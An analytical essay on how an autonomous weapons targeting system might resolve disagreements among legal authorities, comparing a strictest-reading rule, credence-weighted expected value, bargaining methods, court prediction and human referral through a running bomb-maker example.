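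A state's veto covers only its own participation, so another state may still attack the target. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, members could refuse targets they considered illegitimate. Refused missions were not supposed to be reassigned to another ally, but the Americans, who flew about 80 percent of the strikes, attacked most of the refused targets, according to *Legal Factors in Military Planning for Coalition Warfare and Military Interoperability*, an Australian Army journal article. One was the Serbian television studio in Belgrade, where sixteen civilians died. Some states tried to stop American aircraft based on their soil from flying missions against refused targets, and the US air commander recalled that aircraft sometimes had to turn round in mid-flight. Under a true strictest-reading rule, one member's refusal would have barred every member from attacking the studio.

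Later coalitions seem to have managed better. The Americans generally accepted their allies' red cards in Iraq in 2003. In the later campaign against the Islamic State, an Australian officer had the final say on each Australian strike, and crews dropped their bombs less than ten minutes after a request. Air Commodore Philip Gordon, who commanded the Australian air task group in 2016 and 2017, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the Americans sometimes dropped a target after hearing why the Australians had refused it. He also said that refusing lawful strikes from excessive caution could badly damage Australia's standing with its allies, especially when friendly troops were taking losses.

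A refusal can also have political or practical reasons. According to Utrecht University, red-card teams consider whether they are allowed to strike a target, whether they want to, and whether they can with the weapons available. A developer who used red-card records to work out how states read the law would therefore count some political reluctance as legal objection.

Coalitions also divide the work according to what each state's rules allow. In the Australian-led force sent to East Timor in 1999, Australia and the United States accepted lethal force to defend property, but Britain, Canada and New Zealand accepted it only where human life was also at stake, so planners could not assign their troops to guard an airfield. In Iraq in 2003, Australia could not refuel American aircraft that carried anti-personnel mines because it had joined the treaty banning them. The disadvantage is that states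 with looser rules end up doing more of the fighting and running a greater risk of casualties (Claerman 2024, *IHL, IHRL, and Legal Interoperability in International Military Operations*).

This division of labour has a legal basis. States answer for their own forces under their own obligations, so the same act can be lawful for one ally and unlawful for another. Goddard explains that a state is responsible for assisting an ally's wrongful act only if it knows the circumstances and the act would be unlawful for both states. This test is easy to apply to mines, because one state has joined the treaty and the other has not. It is harder to apply to the attack on the bomb-maker. The United States and its allies accept the same rule on direct participation, so a court that preferred the ICRC's reading of it could hold that the attack was unlawful for all of them. An ally that refused to drop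 the bomb but supplied the coordinates might then be responsible for assisting the attack.

Coalition practice therefore supports the strictest-reading rule less than one might expect. Allies mostly use their stricter readings to limit their own conduct. A state that programmed its system to obey every reading would let outsiders veto its actions, a power its allies do not normally demand.

### Proposals for shared autonomous systems

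The coalition precedent fits better when several states contribute to a single machine. If one ally's sensors find a target, another's network passes it on and a third's drone attacks it, it may be impossible to excuse an ally that objects. *Who Fires The Shot?* (Oktenli, 2026), written by an independent researcher for Geopolitical Monitor, proposes a protocol for such cases. Each state would publish a machine-readable profile of how much autonomy it allows a weapon and under what conditions. Software would compare the profiles and cap the coalition's autonomy at the highest level that every participant accepts. It would recalculate the cap when a state joined, left or changed its profile. If the system lost contact with a state whose agreement it needed, its authority would shrink until it had fresh authorisation.

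Oktenli calls the cap a computable form of NATO's caveats, which he describes as the intersection of what members are willing to do. Goddard and Zwanenburg describe caveats somewhat differently, as restricting the state that makes them and leaving its allies free. The cap, by contrast, restricts everyone taking part. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) outlines a design closer to existing practice, in which contracts between national AI systems record each state's caveats.

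The cap limits how much a machine may do without a human. It does not determine whom anyone may attack, so two allies could agree that a human must approve every strike and still disagree about whether they may attack the bomb-maker. The protocol also does not always require unanimity over targets. In Oktenli's example of a naval patrol by the United States, Japan, India and Australia, any two of the four can by default authorise an attack on a category of target that the coalition has vetted beforehand. Two states could therefore authorise an attack despite another's objection, unless that objection had already shaped the list of vetted categories.

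In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026), Oktenli recommends that a shared NATO system default to the most restrictive threshold that any participating state has declared, and that it log which threshold it applied. The log would be useful whichever rule a coalition adopted, because investigators of a disputed strike could at least establish whose limits the system had applied. Publishing the thresholds, however, could let an enemy look for the points at which allied systems hold fire.

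### When a ban leaves worse options

The rule checks each act against the law without comparing the acts with each other. Suppose an attack with one weapon would probably kill two civilians and an attack with another would probably kill six. If one reading forbids the first weapon and every reading permits the second, only the more harmful attack remains in S.

The United States makes this kind of argument against the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over an area. Many bomblets fail to explode at first and can kill civilians long after a battle. According to Articles of War, the American position is that the alternatives are sometimes more dangerous. For example, if enemy troops are standing in the open near buildings where civilians are sheltering, a large bomb may bring the buildings down. The Manual also mentions military objectives such as dams, where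 heavy bombing could release the water.

The United States makes a similar case for incendiary weapons. The treaty protocol that restricts them forbids dropping them from the air on a military objective among civilians. The United States joined the protocol in 2009 but reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against such targets when it judges that they would cause less harm than other weapons. One of its examples is an enemy biological weapons facility, because burning it may reduce the risk of releasing the germs.

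The dam is a poor example against the strictest-reading rule. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a dam if the attack may release enough water to cause severe civilian losses. The United States rejects that article, but a system consulting states that accept it would rule out both the heavy bombs and the cluster munitions, so it would not choose the worse weapon. The example of troops near a shelter is harder to answer, though the rule on excessive civilian harm might still forbid using the large bomb.

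Another reply to both arguments is that the rule permits the remaining options without ordering anyone to use them, and a commander can call off the attack. Supporters of the cluster ban can add that the American comparison probably undercounts deaths from unexploded bomblets, which happen later and to people nobody was watching. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust an optimistic estimate made before a strike, but it doesn't show that the ban always saves lives.

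Tear gas is a better test than cluster munitions, where the main disagreement is over which states have joined the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids using riot control agents as a "method of warfare". Germany reads this broadly, and its 2013 manual prohibits irritants for fighting an adversary in armed conflict. The United States reads it more narrowly and allows some defensive uses to save lives, including when attackers use civilians as a screen. A guard post facing such an attack might have both tear gas and a machine gun. The strictest reading would rule out the gas but leave the gun lawful against the attackers, subject to the usual limits on harm to civilians. Advocates of the broad ban worry that soldiers who see a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is lethal and may retaliate with something worse. This is a sensible reason for a general prohibition, but in this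 case the prohibition could lead to deaths that tear gas might have avoided.

### Duties that leave no lawful option

If the law only forbids things, the rule always leaves at least one option, because doing nothing breaks no prohibition and so stays in S. But S can be empty if the law also imposes duties to act, because one reading may require an act that another forbids.

Following the strictest reading can leave a system with no permitted action when one reading requires what another forbids. Such a conflict arose over prisoners in the Korean War. Article 118 of the Third Geneva Convention requires states to release and repatriate prisoners of war without delay once active hostilities end. China and North Korea insisted that this meant all prisoners. The United Nations Command refused to send back men who did not want to go, and the dispute delayed an armistice for more than a year. A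 system following the strictest reading could not have sent an unwilling man home, because one reading forbade it. It also could not have kept him or released him elsewhere, because the other reading required his return.

Targeting law produces fewer such traps because many of its duties are conditional. For example, when two targets offer a similar military advantage, an attacker must choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians less. If two authorities disagree about which target that is, the attacker can satisfy both by attacking neither. A duty to protect other people is more troublesome. Suppose the bomb-maker lives in occupied territory, where the occupying power has a duty to maintain public order and safety. A lawyer might argue that if nobody can arrest him, the occupier must stop him by force. Neither the United States nor the ICRC has taken that position on this man, but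 a system that consulted such a reading alongside the ICRC's could neither attack him nor leave him alone.

When no action satisfies both readings, a designer can have the system put prohibitions ahead of duties or refer every such case to a human. Either may be reasonable, but neither follows from a rule to obey the strictest reading, since each reading is strict in its own way.

### Combining the strictest parts

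The formula uses the overall verdict of each reading. A careless designer might instead split the readings into parts and apply the strictest answer to each part, but the system can then forbid an act that every authority permits.

If the man with a standing role planting bombs for the group is asleep at home and cannot be arrested, all three readings permit an attack on him. The United States permits it because of his membership, and the ICRC because of his continuous combat function. Israel's Supreme Court classifies such people as civilians, but he is not protected while he rests under its ruling on chains of attacks. The Court also requires an arrest instead of an attack where one is possible.

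The system could also take the strictest answer to each question separately. The Israeli court is the strictest on whether the man is a civilian, because it classes him as one. The ICRC is the strictest on how long a civilian loses protection, because it restores protection after each act. Together, these answers mean that nobody may attack the man while he sleeps, a view none of the three authorities holds. The court could class him as a civilian because it was more flexible about how long civilians lose protection, and the ICRC could be strict about that because it had a separate category for people with a lasting combat role.

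A system that keeps each reading whole within a single case can still mix readings across cases. Articles of War describes the rules of war as a balance that states strike between military necessity and humanity, and states may accept one limit because they have kept a freedom elsewhere. Britain, for example, accepts Additional Protocol I's ban on attacking civilians but reserves a right of reprisal. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians and ignores a formal warning, the British government may decide at the highest level to take measures that the Protocol would otherwise forbid, solely to make the enemy stop. A system that followed a stricter state on reprisals and Britain on everything else would apply a body of law that Britain never agreed to. Its designer could not claim to be implementing the British position, even though many people would be glad to see reprisals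 against civilians ruled out.

### Every new authority tightens the rule

Adding a reading can remove acts from S but can never put one back:

S ∩ Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ S

If each new authority forbade 5 percent of the acts still permitted, ten new authorities would leave about 60 percent of the acts originally permitted (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The loss would probably be slower in practice because real readings overlap, and a second authority that agreed with the ICRC on everything would change nothing. But adding an authority can never make a forbidden act permissible. The quality of arguments plays no part in the rule, so a poorly argued objection forbids an act even when a well-argued American reading permits it.

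A disagreement about whether an armed conflict exists could have a much larger effect. Germany, for instance, did not at first consider itself a party to an armed conflict in Afghanistan, although it had troops in the NATO force there. Outside armed conflict, the law generally allows lethal force only against an immediate threat to life. A reading that no armed conflict exists would therefore remove nearly every planned strike from S, including strikes on fighters whom both the United States and the ICRC consider lawful targets.

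So the rule works only with a closed list of authorities, and whoever draws up the list makes most of the legal decisions. An open list would also let an enemy government publish a reading to block attacks on its own forces.

### Why an acquittal is not a permission

Developers need to take special care when they encode criminal judgments. Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly. If the definition is ambiguous, they must adopt the interpretation that favours the accused, because people should be able to know beforehand what they can go to prison for.

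If the court tried an officer for ordering the attack on the bomb-maker, the relevant war crime would be intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. If the judges found "direct part" ambiguous, Article 22(2) would push them towards the broader American reading, because it helps the officer. They might then acquit without deciding that the attack was lawful. They could also acquit because the prosecution failed to prove intent, or because the officer made an honest mistake about the facts.

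An attack can still breach IHL after a defendant is acquitted, because a state's responsibility does not depend on a conviction. A system that recorded the acquittal as "lawful" would treat a rule meant to protect defendants as permission to kill. It is safer to record "no reading" unless the judges held that the attack was lawful. A conviction is more informative, since the court has found the conduct criminal even on a narrow interpretation. The same caution applies to Gotovina's acquittal by a different tribunal, because the appeal judges did not hold that armies may shell towns.

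### The principle that favours the state

An older tradition in international law favours the less restrictive reading. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided a dispute over the *Lotus*, a French steamer that had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting it to prosecute the French officer on watch. The court answered that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. A related maxim, *in dubio mitius* ("in doubt, the milder"), favours the treaty interpretation that places the lighter burden on the state.

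This principle would let a state attack the bomb-maker if at least one tenable reading permitted it, so the system would not need every reading to permit the attack. Supporters can argue that states agreed to specific limits on how they fight, not to every stricter interpretation that someone might later propose.

The principle has lost much of its force as a guide to reading treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The Convention does not include a preference for the reading that imposes the lighter burden. In a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice agreed that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed. But it added that this was no reason to assume from the outset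 that the limits a treaty does contain should be read narrowly.

The maxim is also an odd fit for IHL. It makes most sense for a bargain between two states, where doubt about what one state conceded is a reason to read the concession narrowly. But the rules protecting civilians benefit people who took no part in the negotiations. Additional Protocol I also contains the Martens clause, which keeps civilians under the protection of the principles of humanity in cases that the treaties do not cover. These points suggest that doubt alone is a weak ground for killing the bomb-maker, but they don't prove that the ICRC is right about him. The Martens clause is vague, and American lawyers can accept it while maintaining that the treaty's exception for direct participation covers him.

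A simpler reply is that the principle, even if correct, concerns what the law allows. A state may choose not to carry out a lawful attack, and rules of engagement regularly forbid such attacks. A state could adopt the strictest-reading rule as the same kind of policy, without conceding that any foreign reading is correct.

Governments might still worry that years of restraint would become customary law and bind them. Since custom depends on a sense of legal obligation, a state can reduce that risk by declaring that it is following a policy. The United States took a similar approach to landmines in 2014, when it adopted limits broadly consistent with the mine ban treaty, except on the Korean Peninsula, without joining the treaty. The Trump administration reversed the policy, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. A government could reverse a strictest-reading rule just as easily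 if it had adopted the rule as policy.

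## Weighting readings by how likely each is to be correct

Under the strictest-reading rule, a weak legal argument blocks an attack as effectively as a strong one. The credence-weighted rule gives weak arguments less influence. For each reading, someone estimates the probability that it is correct and puts a value on the attack if it is. The system multiplies the two figures, adds up the results, and attacks only if the total is higher than the total for holding fire:

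Σ cᵢ vᵢ(attack) > Σ cᵢ vᵢ(hold fire)

Here cᵢ is the credence in reading i, and vᵢ is the value of an act if reading i is correct. The credences add up to 1.

### The bomb-maker in numbers

Suppose that striking the bomb-maker at his bench is worth 10 if the strike is lawful and −20 if it is unlawful, and that holding fire is worth 0 either way. These numbers are only illustrative. If the system has a credence of 0.4 in the ICRC's narrow reading, and so 0.6 in the broader American one, the strike is worth

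(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2

The system holds fire even though it rates the strike as more likely lawful than not, because an unlawful strike loses twice as much as a lawful one gains. If the system's credence in the narrow reading is c, the strike's expected value is 10 − 30c, which is negative when c is above one third.

| Credence in the narrow reading | Value of the strike | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
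| 0.20 | 4 | Attack |
| 0.30 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.33 | 0.1 | Attack |
| 0.34 | −0.2 | Hold fire |
| 0.40 | −2 | Hold fire |
| 0.50 | −5 | Hold fire |

The verdict changes when the credence rises from 0.33 to 0.34, and no lawyer could defend such a fine distinction. An honest lawyer might say only that the credence is between 0.2 and 0.5. The value of the strike could then be anywhere from 4 to −5, so the system can't tell whether to strike. A second opinion from a human would be most useful in this range. An enemy who knew the threshold would also have a reason to push the credence across it.

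The values matter as much as the credences. The break-even credence is the gain from a lawful strike divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from an unlawful one, here 10 / (10 + 20). If the loss doubles to 40, the break-even credence falls to 0.2, and if the loss halves to 10, it rises to 0.5. An official who wanted more strikes could lower the loss assigned to an unlawful strike without changing the lawyers' credences.

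The formula can also rank several options. Suppose that destroying the workshop while it is empty is worth 7 on both readings, a little less than a lawful strike because the man could start again elsewhere. Striking him is then better only if 10 − 30c is more than 7, which requires a credence in the narrow reading below 0.1. The strictest-reading rule would also allow destroying the empty workshop, but would not rank it above doing nothing. At the guard post, a system using the formula could choose tear gas over a machine gun if its designers rated a possible breach of the gas ban as less serious than the extra deaths.

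Mistakes about facts often average out over many strikes, but a mistake about the law is repeated in every strike that relies on it. If a system misidentifies one target in ten, a hundred strikes will produce about ten errors. But if the ICRC is right about one man who builds bombs to stockpile, it is right about all of them. At a credence of 0.3, the formula values a hundred such strikes at 100 in total, but the state faces a 70 percent chance of gaining 1,000 and a 30 percent chance of losing 2,000 by unlawfully killing a hundred people. A government might accept those odds for one urgent strike and reasonably refuse them as a policy.

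### Putting military gain and legal wrong on one scale

The American reading permits the strike but doesn't recommend it. The value of 10 is a military judgment about the bombs the man would otherwise make, not a legal one. On legal grounds alone, holding fire is safer, because it is lawful on both readings and the strike is lawful on only one. So the credence-weighted rule permits more than the strictest-reading rule only because it weighs military gain against the risk of breaking the law.

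Many lawyers will object to weighing military advantage against the chance that an attack is unlawful. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), a commander may weigh military advantage against incidental harm to civilians, but no amount of advantage justifies deliberately attacking a protected civilian. The best reply is that the rule weighs advantage against the risk of a breach, not a known breach, and armies already take such risks when they are unsure of the facts. This reply is incomplete because IHL does not similarly permit armies to risk being wrong about what its rules mean.

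Weighting also requires a common scale for what is at stake under each reading. Philosophers have struggled with the same problem in the debate over moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, a rule with the same form as the credence-weighted one, which requires comparing how much is at stake under different theories. They argue that such comparisons are often meaningful, but Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that no method of making them is widely accepted. It is hard to see how to compare an absolute ban on eating pork with a utilitarian's sum of pleasures and pains.

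The bomb-maker's case is easier than that because American and ICRC lawyers both condemn deliberate attacks on protected civilians and differ over whether he is protected. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Sophie is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether a chicken counts as a person. She doesn't need to compare two theories of wrongness. It therefore seems fair to use one figure for the wrongness of an unlawful strike. The comparison is much harder when the choice is between different kinds of breach, such as using tear gas or shooting more people.

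One proposed solution is to rescale the readings so that each has equal influence, for instance by giving the best and worst options the same values under every reading. With only two options, this removes any difference in stakes between the readings. The strike becomes worth 1 on the broad reading and −1 on the narrow one, holding fire stays at 0, and the break-even credence rises from one third to one half. The rule then follows whichever reading is more likely and no longer reflects the judgment that an unlawful killing is worse than a missed opportunity.

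### Acting on the likeliest reading alone

A simpler method is to pick the reading with the highest credence and ignore the rest. Philosophers call the moral version "My Favourite Theory". The method requires no values, and it resembles what most armies do when they follow their own manual. If the American reading has a credence of 0.6, the method permits the strike.

The method ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 51 percent confident in a view that treats a choice as minor and 49 percent confident in one that treats it as grave. Following the first view seems reckless. An army would be open to the same criticism if it killed someone because it thought the reading that permitted the killing was 51 percent likely to be correct.

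The result also depends on how lawyers count the readings, even when they agree about the law. The American case for striking the bomb-maker could rest on his contribution to the fighting or on his membership of the armed group. A lawyer who treats these as one reading gives it a probability of 0.6, and the strike goes ahead. A lawyer who treats them as two readings might give each 0.3. The ICRC's reading, at 0.4, is then the most likely, and the system holds fire.

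The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose counting two theories as one only if they give the same instructions in every situation the person will face. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have very little credence in any single theory. In their example, someone has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 variants of a rival view. Utilitarianism is the favourite theory, even though all 98 variants oppose its advice. Military manuals would also be counted separately, because almost any two of them differ somewhere.

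Another method avoids the counting problem by choosing the act most likely to be permissible. This can be a real alternative for dinner choices or medical treatment, but in targeting it usually gives the same result as the strictest-reading rule. The strike has a 60 percent chance of being lawful, while holding fire is lawful on both readings, so the system would hold fire however small the doubt about the strike.

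### Letting the readings bargain

Newberry and Ord develop the "moral parliament", an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is thought to be correct, and the delegates bargain and then vote. They bargain as though a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, which gives a majority a reason to make concessions. The option with the most votes actually wins, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck.

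In the bomb-maker case, the broad reading would have 60 delegates and the narrow one 40. If the only options are to strike or hold fire, the delegates have nothing to bargain over and the strike wins, even though holding fire has the higher expected value. Adding the option of destroying the empty workshop changes the result. The 60 delegates expect 6 from the lottery (0.6 × 10) and 7 from destroying the workshop, so they accept the compromise. The other 40 also accept it, because they expect −12 from the lottery.

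The methods compare as follows when the credence in the narrow reading is 0.4.

| Method | Strike or hold fire | Empty workshop added as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest reading | Hold fire | Hold fire or destroy the workshop |
| Expected value | Hold fire | Destroy the workshop |
| Likeliest reading alone | Strike allowed | Strike still allowed |
| Act most likely to be lawful | Hold fire | Hold fire or destroy the workshop |
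| Parliament | Strike | Destroy the workshop |

Newberry and Ord acknowledge serious flaws in the parliament. When it considers options in pairs, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Bundling many decisions together reduces this problem by letting delegates trade votes, but it makes the outcome very hard to work out. Vote-trading is also an ugly way to choose targets. The narrow delegates might accept a strike on the bomb-maker in return for sparing an oil refinery next week, and no government would want to explain that to a court or to the man's family. The parliament's search for compromises is sensible, but the expected-value formula will also find them if someone includes them among the options.

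### When one extreme reading takes over

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this danger with Doug, who can save ten lives by lying. He is 99 percent sure that he should lie, but has 1 percent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means infinitely bad, the 1 percent outweighs the 99 percent, and Doug should not lie.

Large finite numbers have much the same effect. If a designer sets the value of an unlawful strike at −10,000 to show how seriously the state takes the law, the break-even credence falls to about 0.1 percent. A reading with a 0.2 percent chance of being correct would then stop the attack, and the designer has accidentally recreated the strictest-reading rule. The error can also favour killing. If a far-fetched reading imposes a duty to stop the bomb-maker, and the designer values a breach of that duty at −10,000, a 0.2 percent credence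 makes holding fire worth −20, so striking him would look better. With infinite values on both sides, the sum is undefined.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that the same trouble arises when the uncertainty is about facts, and they know of no wholly satisfactory solution. A military could cap the values that readings assign. Philosophers have found problems with caps in general, but a cap seems easy to defend here because the readings disagree about a single death, and there is little reason for one reading to count it 500 times more heavily than another. Ignoring every reading below a minimum credence, say 5 percent, is less attractive because someone could split a reading with 8 percent credence into two variants with 4 percent each, and both would be ignored.

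### Where the credences come from

A probability can describe what a person knows about a legal reading, even though the reading is either correct or not. Some people doubt this, and MacAskill and colleagues answer a similar objection about morality with the example of the thousandth digit of π. The digit is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it should give a probability of 0.1 to its being a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

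The comparison is limited because anyone can settle the bet by computing the digit, while the dispute over the bomb-maker may never end. The law may also have no answer to his case, and then there would be no "correct" reading to assign a credence to. A designer could reinterpret the credence as the strength of the legal arguments, but the reason for multiplying it by −20 would then be less clear.

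Software could estimate how likely each reading is to be correct, but those estimates are hard to check on the cases that matter. The spread of verdicts on He and colleagues' panel doesn't show which verdict is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Demir wanted these probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.7 should be right about 70 percent of the time. The test asked models to pick the correct legal holding from a list, but Demir had removed the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions.

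On questions where no option was right, ordinary language models still picked an option 38 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model. The most cautious decision model did so 30 percent of the time. Requiring a decision model to agree before accepting a language model's answer halved the number of wrong citations. This check would help a system that might otherwise invent a tribunal ruling on the bomb-maker. But Demir could measure calibration because the test had an answer key, and a contested case has none. A model might be well calibrated on settled questions and still be badly wrong about disputes between governments and the ICRC.

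Another approach is to count the authorities on each side, but this counts some evidence twice when they rely on one another. Suppose a lawyer starts with a credence of 0.2 in the narrow reading, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks an independent endorsement is 1.5 times as likely if the reading is correct as if it is not. The ICRC's endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the credence to 0.27, so the strike goes ahead. Denmark's manual also endorses the reading, but it partly adopts the ICRC's guidance. If the lawyer still counts Denmark as a second independent endorsement, the credence rises to 0.36 and the system holds fire.

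If Denmark copied the guidance, its manual adds no evidence. If Danish lawyers examined the arguments and could have rejected them, the manual adds some, though less than an independent conclusion would. Denmark adopted only part of the guidance, which suggests that its lawyers did examine the arguments. The same distinction applies to Melzer's citations of the *Strugar* judgment and to manuals whose drafters borrow from the American manual.

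An authority's interests also affect how much weight its reading deserves. The United States fights often and has reasons to prefer broad targeting rules, while the ICRC exists largely to protect war's victims. Their views of the bomb-maker are therefore unsurprising, and neither is strong evidence for its reading. An American manual that adopted the narrow reading would be much stronger evidence, because it would restrict the United States itself.

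But copying can also change the law. If enough states adopted the ICRC's reading and followed it from a sense of legal obligation, it could become customary law even if none of them had thought much about it. Their agreement would be good evidence that the reading is correct now, though poor evidence that it was correct in 2009. A system that discounted every borrowed opinion would miss this change.

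### Predicting what a court would decide

Predicting how courts would rule could give the system a firmer basis for its credences. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that governments should use only AI agents designed to obey important laws. They also ask how such an agent should act when the law is unclear. An agent that relies on its own legal reasoning may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, because that ties it to an existing human authority.

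The agent must predict whether an act is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon, since none of these makes an act legal. They compare the task to an "Erie guess", in which a US federal court applying a state's law predicts how that state's highest court would rule. The federal judge may not base that prediction on a belief that a state judge takes bribes.

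A designer also has to exclude the chance that no court will hear the case. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a court would rule the strike unlawful if it heard the case, but only a 5 percent chance that any court will hear it. A program that multiplied the two would get 2 percent and value the strike at 9.4 instead of −2, because it would be using the risk of getting caught as the chance that the strike is unlawful.

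O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. American judges have largely deferred to the government over detention, and a strike on the bomb-maker abroad may never come before them. An acquittal at the International Criminal Court would not show that the strike was lawful. Israel's Supreme Court might first ask whether troops could have arrested the bomb-maker. The choice of court therefore affects the predicted ruling and can even determine it.

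If the system instead predicted the ruling of an imagined ideal court that had to decide whether the strike was lawful, it would be giving its own legal opinion, because there would be no past judgments by that court to learn from. Predicting court rulings looks useful where a particular court regularly hears similar cases, but much less useful in this man's case.

### Legal opinions that grade their own confidence

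American tax lawyers already attach rough probabilities to disputed law. A company considering an aggressive deduction can ask a lawyer for an opinion on whether the deduction would survive a challenge, and the wording of the opinion indicates how sure the lawyer is.

| Wording of the opinion | Usual meaning, as a chance of success |
|---|---|
| "Will" | 90 percent or more |
| "Should" | Roughly 70 to 80 percent |
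| "More likely than not" | Above 50 percent |
| "Substantial authority" | Around 40 percent |
| "Reasonable basis" | Around 20 to 25 percent |

Of these grades, only "more likely than not" has an official number. The numbers for the others are professional conventions, but the grades still affect whether a taxpayer is penalized. Outside tax shelters, a taxpayer who loses but had substantial authority for the position will generally owe the tax but not the penalty for understating it. A taxpayer with only a reasonable basis generally avoids that penalty only if they disclosed the position on the return.

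Several features of the system would suit targeting. When a lawyer judges whether there is substantial authority for a tax position, US Treasury regulations forbid considering the chance that nobody will audit the return. Considering that kind of chance is the mistake that turned −2 into 9.4. The regulations also list what counts as authority. Court decisions count, but treatises and lawyers' opinions do not, although the sources behind an opinion may. This sensibly guards against counting one argument twice.

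With the values used for the bomb-maker, the strike requires a credence in the American reading above two thirds. A "more likely than not" opinion would fall short, so the lawyer would have to write something close to a "should" opinion. Lawyers would probably find it easier to choose between those two grades than between 0.66 and 0.67.

Tax lawyers can more easily learn when they have been too confident, because courts regularly decide tax cases. A taxpayer who loses can also put things right by paying what they owe with interest, whereas a wrongful killing can't be undone. Even in tax law, the grades haven't prevented abuse. During the tax-shelter boom around 2000, some law firms sold favourable opinions on schemes that courts later rejected. A military lawyer whose commander wants a strike also faces pressure to give a favourable opinion, though of a different kind.

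### The best view and the available view

Government lawyers who advise on war rarely express their confidence in a reading of the law as a percentage. They argue instead about which readings they may give. According to Pearlstein (2022), in *Lawyering the Presidency*, some former government lawyers hold that they must always give the "best view" of the law, while others from the same party hold that they may offer policymakers every "legally available" interpretation. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, gives the president and executive agencies legal advice that they generally treat as binding. Its *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* requires candid and independent advice even when it conflicts with what policymakers want.

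The best-view standard works like acting on the most likely reading alone. The availability standard requires only that a reading be good enough to defend, perhaps like the tax lawyer's "reasonable basis". Suppose the American reading of the bomb-maker's case had a credence of 0.25. The best-view standard would forbid the strike, the availability standard might permit it, and the expected-value formula would give it a value of −12.5.

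*The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (Bauer, 2018) defends a version of the more permissive standard. Bauer, who was White House Counsel under President Obama, argues that in a national security crisis there may be no best view of the law, or the best may be only barely better than its rivals. He adds that lawyers can present a policy disagreement as a legal one. He would let a president act on any reasonable reading that lawyers reached in good faith, provided the government published its legal position and explained how it arrived there. His examples include the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the president had decided to act and lawyers had to find a legal basis. Critics writing for Lawfare reply that Bauer exaggerates how much his standard differs from what defenders of the best view already accept.

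Even if the argument holds for a president in a rare crisis, it fits a targeting system poorly. Almost any strike in a war can look urgent, and a system may review thousands of nominations. Bauer observes that a resourceful lawyer can nearly always build a credible case. A language model can do so in seconds for every name on the list, so the "available" standard would soon exclude very little. Publishing the legal reasoning is also a weaker check when that reasoning concerns secret intelligence about a particular man.

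A permissive reading can encourage the use of force. Pearlstein surveyed more than three dozen former senior US national security officials who served between 2001 and 2017. They took legal advice seriously, and one recalled never being in the White House situation room without a lawyer. But when officials wanted a politically acceptable reason not to act, advice that action was lawful could leave them without one. A commander with private doubts about the bomb-maker might find it hard to hold back when the screen shows "lawful". Showing that the verdict rests on a reading with a credence of 0.6 would at least make those doubts easier to act on.

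### Authority and odds

A lawyer might object that weighting readings misunderstands law. Legal systems settle disputes by giving someone the power to decide them, and the decision binds even people who think it is probably wrong. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, which govern how other rules are made, as part of how law deals with its own ambiguity. Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, describes how a president's reading of the War Powers Resolution, a statute on the use of military force, prevailed because the president had the final say for the executive branch, although the attorney general disagreed and the reading was not the "best" one. On this view, an American officer should apply the Manual to the bomb-maker without asking whether it has a 60 percent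 chance of being right.

This is a strong objection to a machine that overrules its own government. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, without answering, whether a law-following agent that rejected a president's interpretation would intrude on the president's authority. It would be strange for an army to buy software that treated the army's own manual as one opinion among several unless someone had decided that it should.

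The objection is weaker when the disagreement is between authorities. A president can settle what a rule means for American forces but not for Denmark, the ICRC or an international court, and contested cases arise because nobody can settle it for all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that predicting courts may be a reasonable way to act under legal uncertainty, even if law is more than a prediction of what courts will do. A system can likewise use credences to guide its decision without treating them as what makes a strike lawful.

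A government could also use its authority to adopt the credence-weighted rule, much as it adopts rules of engagement. It would set the credences and values in advance, and the system would apply them as orders. Soldiers would still be following their government's decision, and its officials would have to answer for the numbers they chose, including the credence of 0.4 and the value of −20.

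## Referring the disagreement to a human

A government that would rather not assign probabilities to competing legal readings can have its system stop and ask a person to decide. The system would send that person the bomb-maker's file, with a note that the American and ICRC readings differ about him. This leaves most of the design open, because someone still has to decide what makes the system ask, whom it asks, what that person sees, how long they have, what the system does if nobody answers, and what it records.

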